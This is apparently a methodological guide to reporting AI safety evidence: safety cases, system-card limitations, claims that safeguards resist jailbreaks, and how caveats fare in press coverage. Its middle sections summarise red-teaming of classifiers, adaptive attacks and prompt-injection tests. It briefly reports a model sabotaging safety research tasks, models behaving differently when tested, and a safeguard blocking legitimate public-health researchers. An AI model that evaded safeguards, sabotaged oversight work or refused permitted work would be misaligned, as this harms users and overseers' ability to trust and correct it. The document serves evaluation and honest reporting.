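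Counter-cases directly address confirmation bias by assigning someone to find faults. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A developer can assign its own staff to do this, but those staff share its assumptions and incentives, and may learn which objections are welcome.

Independent reviewers are less likely to have that problem, but they take time. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of comments. DeepMind had expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the review appeared eleven months after the case. To influence a release, reviewers would have to start while the developer is still building the argument.

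Neither answer helps if nobody uses the result. Barrett and colleagues accept that a safety case alone does not show that decision-makers understand the risks, and they want reviewers to look for evidence of that understanding. The best evidence would be that the developer delayed or changed a release because of a defeater.

Explicit withdrawal conditions make a safety case harder to ignore once it is written. They are particularly important for inability cases, because developers are usually working to improve the abilities that the model supposedly lacks. DeepMind's four-month limit was a start, but the reviewers wanted measurable conditions tied to the model version, its deployment and its capabilities. Alder 2's developer could write: "We will withdraw this claim if we give Alder 2 new tools, if a novice gets from one of the nine footholds to the target files, or if an outside team takes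 over three of the 24 networks. Our head of security checks these conditions every month and can suspend access without further approval."

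## Writing limitations sections and system cards

Most safety results reach readers in a paper or a system card, not in a full safety case. The author has to describe any doubts about the results in a limitations section and decide which also belong in the summary.

### What a useful limitation contains

Alder 2, the invented model from earlier sections, took over none of 24 simulated company networks. Its developer might write this about the test:

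"Readers should interpret our evaluation results with caution because simulated environments may not fully capture real-world conditions, and future elicitation techniques may reveal further capabilities."

All of this is true, and the developer could paste it into any other report. Nobody can tell from it whether the result is too reassuring or too alarming. A useful version follows one threat to the conclusion all the way through:

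"We did not fine-tune Alder 2, so the result probably understates what it could do for an attacker who can retrain it. The effect could be large. An older model of ours took control of four of the same networks before we fine-tuned it for hacking, and 15 afterwards. We left fine-tuning out because customers can't fine-tune Alder 2 and the work would have taken six weeks. This result is not evidence that we could safely publish the model's weights."

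Readers now know the probable direction of the error, roughly how large it could be, what the developer didn't test and why, and which inference to avoid. The size is usually the hardest to estimate. An author who has no earlier model to base an estimate on can still give the direction and say that the size is unknown.

Limitations can bias a result in different directions. The test networks had no defenders, which makes Alder 2 look more dangerous than it would be against a company with a security team. If the developer lists this beside the missing fine-tuning without saying which way each biases the result, a reader may assume that the two cancel out. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* recommends that medical authors report the direction and magnitude of each bias, and any strengths that outweigh the limitations. The main strength of the Alder 2 evaluation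 is that the same test detected the ability in another model.

A good limitations section achieves little if the conclusion doesn't reflect it. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, a survey of 300 biomedical publications, found 219 that acknowledged at least one limitation, but 183 of those did not temper their conclusions. Authors can check for this by rereading the conclusion after they finish the limitations. If they leave it unchanged, the conclusion is too strong unless the limitations don't matter.

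### Where to put the main caveat

The most important caveat belongs in the abstract, the headline figure and the summary table, because people read those parts and later writers copy them. *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers* reports that almost all science and health researchers read the abstract first, and a significant proportion stop there. In *International Evidence-Based Medicine Survey of the Veterinary Profession*, 77% of the 1,448 respondents who read papers listed the abstract among the parts they read most, and 68% listed the conclusions. *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers* reports that experienced researchers used the words "results", "figures" and "abstract" most when they gave advice on reading a first paper.

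People who act on results read selectively too. *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers* found that they used the abstract as a "gateway" when judging whether a review could inform their decisions. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, 17% of the French physicians read only the conclusion of a radiology report.

These studies rely on what people say they read, and none covers system cards. The evidence on cards is mostly anecdotal. One participant in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people would read a whole card on the job. Some cards are now as long as a book. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and even a blogger who regularly reviews such cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* to skipping parts of it.

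Yet authors rarely put caveats in the abstract, where people will see them. In the biomedical survey, 73% of publications acknowledged a limitation in the discussion, but only 5% did so in the abstract. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a similar gap in an audit of 12,668 papers that tested AI systems. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% disclosed in the full text whether reasoning was turned on, but only 2.2% did so in the abstract. More than half of the abstracts made claims about a whole class of AI systems. Both problems carry over into clinical and policy papers that rely on the abstracts.

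An abstract has room for one caveat, perhaps two, so it should include whichever would most affect what readers do. For Alder 2, the developer could add, "We did not fine-tune the model, and doing so could greatly raise its success rate." In a figure, the caveat should go in the title or on the chart itself ("Networks taken over, without fine-tuning"), because people often copy an image without its caption. In a table, it should go in the same cell as the score.

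OpenAI's "medium" persuasion rating for GPT-4o is an example of a label that readers needed more detail to interpret. Samadi reviews the evidence for it. On political topics, the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but did better in three of 12 comparisons. In a separate study with more than 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips moved opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as human ones. A week later, the measured effects were −0.72% for the clips and 0.8% for the conversations.

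A one-word label therefore covered both text and voice, and both immediate and lasting effects. Samadi still considers the section relatively strong, because OpenAI published enough detail for readers to check the label. OpenAI could have written "medium for text (marginally), low for voice" in the same box.

The opening summary of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes the reason for the raised risk rating, so even a hurried reader will see it.

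### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test a model for misuse both with and without its safeguards, and report both results. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from the model by defeating them or stealing the weights, while testing with them shows whether they work. If a company reports only the results with safeguards, a model may look well protected when it actually lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and the same safeguards might fail on a more capable successor.

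Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability using chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct chemistry answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
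| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if we consider only the first measure. Using only the second makes o1 look much like Gemini, although o1 has far more knowledge and would be more dangerous if someone got past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues stress that this was a demonstration with arbitrary risk thresholds, not a formal evaluation.

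They found that OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards, while Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards and Google only results with them. They propose that companies unwilling to publish raw scores at least disclose whether the model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance.

For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to measure what the public would get. In one set of misuse attempts, more than half of the conversations with Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's misuse score should be reported with that share.

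Reporting both conditions can also show that a safeguard doesn't clearly help. Samadi discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When the agent operated a computer with extended reasoning, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 8%. But when attackers had 200 attempts at each goal, the share of goals they achieved at least once rose from 42.9% to 50% with safeguards. Those percentages would fit six and seven goals out of 14, so the increase may be only one goal. An author who publishes such percentages should print the number of goals next to them.

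### What reviews of system cards found

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch examined the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. His main complaint was that the models often seemed highly capable in the tests, and the companies didn't explain why those results implied that a model was safe.

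OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, but OpenAI did not say what score would have indicated danger. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for help with biological weapons and that Claude Opus 4 might not be, but it did not make clear which tests it based these judgments on.

Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic had dropped a caveat. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out dangerous ability. In the Claude 4 report, it omitted this and said only that its models were below the threshold. A test that is too easy for one model is unlikely to be hard enough for a stronger one, so reviewers should always compare a new report with the previous one.

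Another finding concerned elicitation. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, while METR had got 0.51 from the older model. The scores apparently depended far more on who ran the test than on which model was tested. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why, so readers could not tell that Anthropic's own figure might be much too low.

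Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he chose the elicitation examples selectively because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. He also accepted that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* is more systematic. Its three analysts applied a reporting standard called STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements.

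A missing detail can greatly change how readers interpret a result. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw a modest improvement. When analysts added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favour because the experts took a harder version of the test.

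OpenAI also used the easier version for o3. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on it, which suggested no progress. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In OpenAI's defence, the test's makers published their recommendation to use the harder version only after the o3 report came out.

None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission may stem from the companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and all twelve got less than 25%. The companies often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and an author can't report how close a model came to a threshold that the company never defined.

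Simula's 2026 audit, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is and compares it with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. One of its main findings is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. The researchers also object that Anthropic reported safety setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The most striking setback is the UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers also list weaker resistance to prompt injection and poorer handling of self-harm.

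Anthropic's two-page executive summary partly supports this criticism. It discloses the decline on suicide and self-harm, but it describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and omits the AISI finding, which appears in a section starting on page 129. On prompt injection, it reports the best result yet on one outside benchmark, so any decline must be on other tests.

Simula's own summary could also use a caveat, because it gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a different response than a rise from 10% to 70%. Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas, and it found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

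All these reviews cover companies that publish a good deal, but many products have no system card of their own. According to University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the AI agents in a recent index have one.

### What the reporting tools require

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about limitations. They answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. According to the guidelines, authors should state any strong assumptions and how well the results hold up if those assumptions fail, and reviewers will not penalise honesty about limitations. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) answers yes because it acknowledges, among other things, that its experiments used automated auditors instead of people. Authors can answer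 the question without saying whether people would have done better or worse.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a much more demanding standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the uncertainty in the score and the results that would overturn the conclusion. No criterion requires a limitations section, but several cover what a good one contains. If a detail might help an attacker, the developer can give it privately to an independent body and publish a statement from that body instead.

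Evaluation Cards, a 2026 database by Reuel and colleagues, is compiled mostly automatically from published sources. It shows whether anyone could rerun a test, how complete the test's documentation is, who reported the score and whether the score is comparable with others. A plain-language view gives each benchmark a "Main caveat". The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the database checks for. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%. For instance, GPT-5's reported scores on one maths benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

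| Tool | Applies to | Who does the work | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Conference papers | Authors, in a few sentences | Whether the paper discusses its limitations |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards | Developers, or outsiders scoring a card | How many of 28 criteria a report meets, fully or partly |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results of all kinds | Mostly software | Repeatability, completeness, source and comparability |

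A developer can do well on all three even if its test is poor. If Alder 2's 24 networks were nearly identical, a perfectly documented result would still be weak evidence. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may engage in "safety-washing" by presenting a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. The researchers therefore avoid letter grades and pass marks, but admit that they can't fully prevent people from misreading the score this way.

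*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a form for restricting claims that may fail because a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The form shows the original claim beside the restricted one, with the reason for the change. Authors could use the same layout for any serious limitation, since it makes them rewrite the claim instead of adding a warning several pages later.

### A ten-minute review

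A reviewer can work through a draft paper or card in this order:

1. Read only the abstract or executive summary, then write down what you would tell a colleague. (2 minutes)
2. Look at the headline figure and the summary table. Would each still be accurate if someone copied it without the surrounding text? (1 minute)
3. Find the strongest safety claim. Check that it names the model version and says whether safeguards were on, and look for the result in the other condition. (1 minute)
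4. Pick the most serious limitation. Does the author give its direction and likely size, explain why nobody tested it, and name the inference to avoid? (2 minutes)
5. Look for the result that would have changed the conclusion. (1 minute)
6. Compare the limitations with those in the previous report, and ask about any that have gone. (1 minute)
7. Search the body for the worst result, starting with outside testers' sections, and check whether it reached the summary. (1 minute)
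8. Reread your note from the first step. If it claims more than the evidence you have now seen supports, send the summary back. (1 minute)

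## Claiming that a safeguard resists jailbreaks

Anyone with an account can start attacking a safeguard on launch day, whereas outsiders need special access to check most of what a system card reports. A single successful attack refutes "our model cannot be jailbroken", so the developer needs a claim that will still be true after an attack succeeds.

### What the claim has to specify

The claim should begin with the harms it covers, because developers protect some topics much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AISI needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that tested only its biology safeguards shouldn't write that "our safeguards" resist jailbreaks.

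Anyone making this claim also has to say whether it covers universal jailbreaks or narrow ones, which unlock only an answer or two. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because building a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need help with most of them. But testers define "universal" differently. In Anthropic's first bug bounty, which paid people for successful attacks, one method had to unlock all ten forbidden questions, and each answer needed at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. A method that unlocked nine questions in ten could therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's.

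Readers need to know who the attackers were, how long they worked, what they could earn, what they knew about the defence, and which layers of it were on.

The claim should also include the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, because a model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak. Blocking harmless requests can hinder legitimate work. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

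### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are a useful case because Anthropic published the results of several rounds of attacks on them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic invited 405 people, from experienced red-teamers to motivated newcomers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part over two months. Anthropic estimated that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and sensibly advertised the total as "over 3,000".

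None of the 113 submitted reports unlocked all ten questions. Nine unlocked more than six at the half-detail standard, so "no universal jailbreak" would have been false if Anthropic had defined a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks most of the questions at that standard. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report unlocked more than five. Sharma and colleagues add that many high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores implied.

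The prototype that survived the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model, and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Human testers had spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but the practical version had faced only automated attacks. A reader who combined the two results would wrongly conclude that the practical version had also withstood human testers. Anthropic's launch post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), distinguishes the two versions but calls their robustness "similar" based on two very different tests.

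In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its safeguard meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The demonstration had eight levels, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. According to The Decoder, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later Anthropic announced that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one.

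Anthropic's narrow claims remained true after the demonstration. The bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, and finding none in 3,000 hours is consistent with a rate of one every 1,000 hours. Anthropic had also warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. But a reader could easily conclude from the paper's subtitle, *Defending against Universal Jailbreaks across Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming*, that the method stops universal jailbreaks, and the demonstration refuted that broader claim.

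Anthropic reported the break well in most respects. It added the results to the original post with a date, named the winners and paid them $55,000 in total. It also disclosed that its automatic grader had refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough and the company did not repair the classifiers during the week. But the post's opening paragraph still says that the prototype was robust to thousands of hours of red-teaming and doesn't mention the demonstration, so someone who reads only that paragraph won't learn that anyone got through.

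### What happened to the successor

Anthropic kept redesigning the classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further rounds of red-teaming. In these rounds, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight target questions at half detail.

| Version | Human effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (bounty) | Over 3,000 hours | 0 |
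| Public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Last-generation system | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage version, which is cheaper to run | 569,000 queries | 0 in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Production version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 |

The result for the two-stage version depended heavily on who attacked it. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, so a reader of the main text would learn only that the bounty participants found none.

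The production version's zero is still encouraging, particularly because that version refused only 0.05% of traffic. But Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also says this version had the lowest successful attack rate of any approach the company had tested. That comparison rests on a single serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that unlocked more than five of the eight questions. The ranking could easily be luck, because if the production version were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage one, testers would still find at most one such vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time.

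The announcement also gets the history slightly wrong. It says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's 2025 post says that jailbreak was found in the public demonstration. The announcement leaves out the four universal jailbreaks that testers later found in a system of the same basic design, after an average of 27 hours each. A developer can avoid these mistakes by keeping one public table of every test, with the version and the outcome, and copying from it each time.

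In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. If software can search for jailbreaks, the number of hours human testers spent without finding one is weaker evidence of how long a safeguard will last.

Successful jailbreaks also vary in how useful they are to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured a model's score on a hard science test under two jailbreaks, and it fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Developers can fairly report such losses, though another jailbreak may lower performance much less.

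### Why a fixed set of attacks gives false reassurance

Many developers test a safeguard against a list of known attacks and report how many succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can mislead. The researchers retested 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

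Nasr and colleagues tested defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, which rose to 96% under the adaptive attack. The most resistant of the four filters they tested still failed 71% of the time. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they were given.

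The low original figures were probably accurate for the attacks on the list. But a developer may have trained the defence on those attacks or similar ones, in which case a good score partly measures memorisation. Public attacks also become less effective over time, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. And a low failure rate on a list is weak evidence about an attacker's chances, because the attacker can keep using the one attack that works or write another.

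The results from Nasr and colleagues are a reason to distrust a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks, but they don't show that every safeguard is worthless. The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes let them see a filter's confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. They tested whether attackers could break each defence, not what resources that would take. They also tested most defences one at a time, and they accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers.

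A fixed list works better as a minimum standard. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts.

| Model | Universal, random search | Universal, chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | About $278 |
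| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The failures are informative because anyone with $58 could repeat them. The passes are much less informative because the test deliberately left out adaptive attacks, and Timm and colleagues say that passing "does not guarantee a secure model". FAR.AI's web summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", which a reader could take for a general verdict. "Held against 1,500 non-adaptive attacks" would have been more precise and nearly as short.

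### Confirmed and contested breaks

Outside testers often announce within days of a model's launch that they have jailbroken it. Before repeating such a report, a writer should find out whether anyone else has confirmed it and whether the jailbreak involves a harm that the safeguard was meant to cover.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A spokesperson said it had first undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. At least three security companies said they had jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Two of them said they got it to give instructions for a petrol bomb. OpenAI replied that it was continually improving its safeguards, but did not confirm or dispute the reports.

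These reports count against a claim that GPT-5 refuses dangerous requests in general. They provide little evidence about the extra safeguards that OpenAI had switched on for the launch, which its *GPT-5 System Card* describes as covering biological and chemical risks. None of the companies reported a universal jailbreak for those risks. The figure of 5,000 hours doesn't show whether the safeguards resist jailbreaks either, since it measures effort, not results.

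The third company, SPLX, gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% with no safety instructions from the customer and 57.1% with a basic set. SPLX called the raw model nearly unusable for businesses. SecurityWeek's headline, *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*, dropped "raw" and so applied the verdict to every configuration. The article also says that the researchers who broke GPT-5 in 24 hours had broken xAI's Grok 4 in two days. Unless the developer or a second team has confirmed these breaks, a careful writer would say that the researchers "reported" them.

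The evidence that GPT-5.5's safeguards were broken is much stronger. OpenAI released the model in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards its strongest set to date. AISI's red team got past the protections against hacking in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* describes the jailbreak as universal. AISI shares its findings with developers, and OpenAI's card has a section on its tests of these safeguards. The six hours are the time the testers spent working, not the time between the launch and their success. OpenAI's claim may also have been true, because its strongest safeguards so far can still be breakable.

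FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, for hacking or anything else. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then, or FAR.AI's test may not have covered the kind of attack AISI used. Either way, anyone who saw only FAR.AI's result would have thought GPT-5.5 was harder to break than it had been for AISI.

Constantin reports that in tests in July 2026, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, and that no model was fully resistant. The headline gives the highest success rate, 88%, without naming the model it belongs to, so a hurried reader may apply it to all of them. In the same month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Claude Fable 5. Both findings can be correct, because getting some dangerous information out of a model is much easier than finding a method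 that works reliably across the whole subject.

Developers and critics can also agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. When the US government acted on a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described the jailbreak as "narrow, non-universal", as Willison noted.

### Stating progress and weakness together

Safeguards have improved, at least for some harms. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two leading systems released six months apart. In the first, an expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in ten minutes. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

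AISI has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Progress has been slower for other harms, for some developers and for models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard it is to jailbreak, and it attributes the improvement mainly to the work developers put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be better protected just because it is more capable.

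The 40-fold figure comes from two systems and one kind of misuse, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* keeps the warning that every system remains vulnerable. But it describes the increase as "between model generations" and doesn't mention that the comparison covered only biological misuse. A reader could easily conclude that AI safeguards in general had become 40 times better.

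An obvious way to report both facts is to join them with "but":

"AISI has broken every system it has tested, but safeguards against biological misuse are improving."

This is accurate, but an editor can cut it at the comma and keep whichever half suits the story. It is safer to express the progress as the time it took to break the system:

"AISI's experts took more than seven hours to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for another released six months earlier."

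Anyone who quotes the improvement from this sentence also has to report that the experts got past the safeguards. The sentence also names the harm and makes clear that only two systems were compared. If there is room, another sentence should say that AISI has broken every system it has tested.

### A launch paragraph

In the invented case of the biological weapons classifier, the launch post said, "Our safeguards withstood 300 hours of expert attack." Suppose that 110 of those hours came after the day-nine update, and that the same twelve testers had broken the previous classifier in six hours. The developer could write:

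"We expect that someone will eventually get past our new biological weapons classifier, but it should take much more work than before. Twelve paid specialists found a universal jailbreak for the previous version in six hours. They found none in 110 hours with the version we are releasing, meaning that no single method unlocked at least eight of ten test questions. Earlier in the project, two of them each got a usable answer to a single question. We tested only in English and through our chat window, not the API, with every safeguard on. This classifier does not cover hacking, other weapons or medical errors. It blocks about one harmless request in 1,000. If anyone finds a universal jailbreak, we will say so at the top of this page."

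## Getting caveats through press releases, news reports and AI summaries

A developer who has written an accurate launch paragraph still depends on other people to shorten it accurately. A press officer writes a release based on it, a reporter writes a story from the release, someone else writes the headline, and some readers see only a chatbot's summary. The most detailed evidence on how these steps affect the reporting of a result comes from health research, where investigators have compared journal articles with the press releases and news stories about them.

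### Where the exaggeration comes from

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. It looked for three ways of going beyond the article: giving more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from data that showed only a correlation, and applying animal research to people.

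| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was therefore already in text the universities had issued. But the data are observational, so they can't show that a more cautious release would have produced a more cautious story. Some findings may tempt everyone who writes about them to exaggerate, and a scientist who approves an overstated release may make the same exaggerated claims to reporters by phone.

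Sumner and colleagues also used the journal article as their baseline, so they didn't count anything the scientists had already overstated there. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) checked both the article abstracts and 70 press releases about randomised trials for spin, meaning any reporting, deliberate or not, that emphasises the benefit of the treatment. They found it in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the releases. When the abstract had spin, so did 93% of the releases, compared with 17% when it didn't. Releases by press officers were no worse than the others. Of the 41 trials that made the news, 21 had stories with spin, and in 17 of those the abstract had it too.

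Spin also changed what people concluded. Reviewers who read the full articles judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials, compared with 79% for reviewers who read only the press releases. The study is small, and its reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as spin, but it suggests that scientists who want accurate news coverage should first make sure their abstract is accurate.

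One kind of spin that Yavchitz and colleagues counted was treating a result that isn't statistically significant as proof of no difference. An AI company's own analysis can create a similar problem. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. According to Asterisk, the model improved students' performance at three stages and experts' at all five, and the combined improvement was significant. But OpenAI reported no significant effect because it treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which set a much higher bar for significance. A press release that repeated this conclusion accurately could still have misled readers.

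Later studies mostly support the 2014 findings. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015. They again found that exaggeration in press releases was associated with exaggeration in news for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice.

### Whether caveats survive, and what they cost

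Cautious press releases can still get coverage, though press officers may fear otherwise. In the 2014 study, exaggerated releases made the news slightly more often, by about seven percentage points for each kind of exaggeration. Those gaps could easily be chance, though the data could not rule out an advantage of 20 points or more. Caveats do not appear to reduce coverage. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues found that few journal press releases qualified their causal claims, but 63% of those that did got coverage, compared with 47% of the rest.

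*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. The trial was randomised because press officers may add caveats mainly to studies that would make the news anyway. For each release, the researchers suggested one of two changes, both or neither: matching the wording of the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, and adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

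The differences between the groups as randomised were small. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% otherwise. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and 10% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. But press offices rejected about four in ten of the suggested statements, and many of their drafts were already cautious, so the groups had similar releases.

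The effects were much larger if we compare releases by what they actually contained. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, 20% of the stories did too, compared with under 1% when it didn't. This comparison is again observational, but it fits the randomised one. The researchers' suggestions raised the share of releases with such a statement from 17% to 40%. If a fifth of the stories about those extra releases repeated it, the total would rise by about five percentage points, which is what the trial found.

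Coverage didn't fall noticeably. In the randomised comparison, 53% of releases made the news when the researchers had suggested a statement and 56% when they hadn't, a difference that could be chance. Readers don't seem to mind caveats either. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott and colleagues, 2019), which Adams and colleagues cite, found that caveats made researchers seem less confident without making readers less interested.

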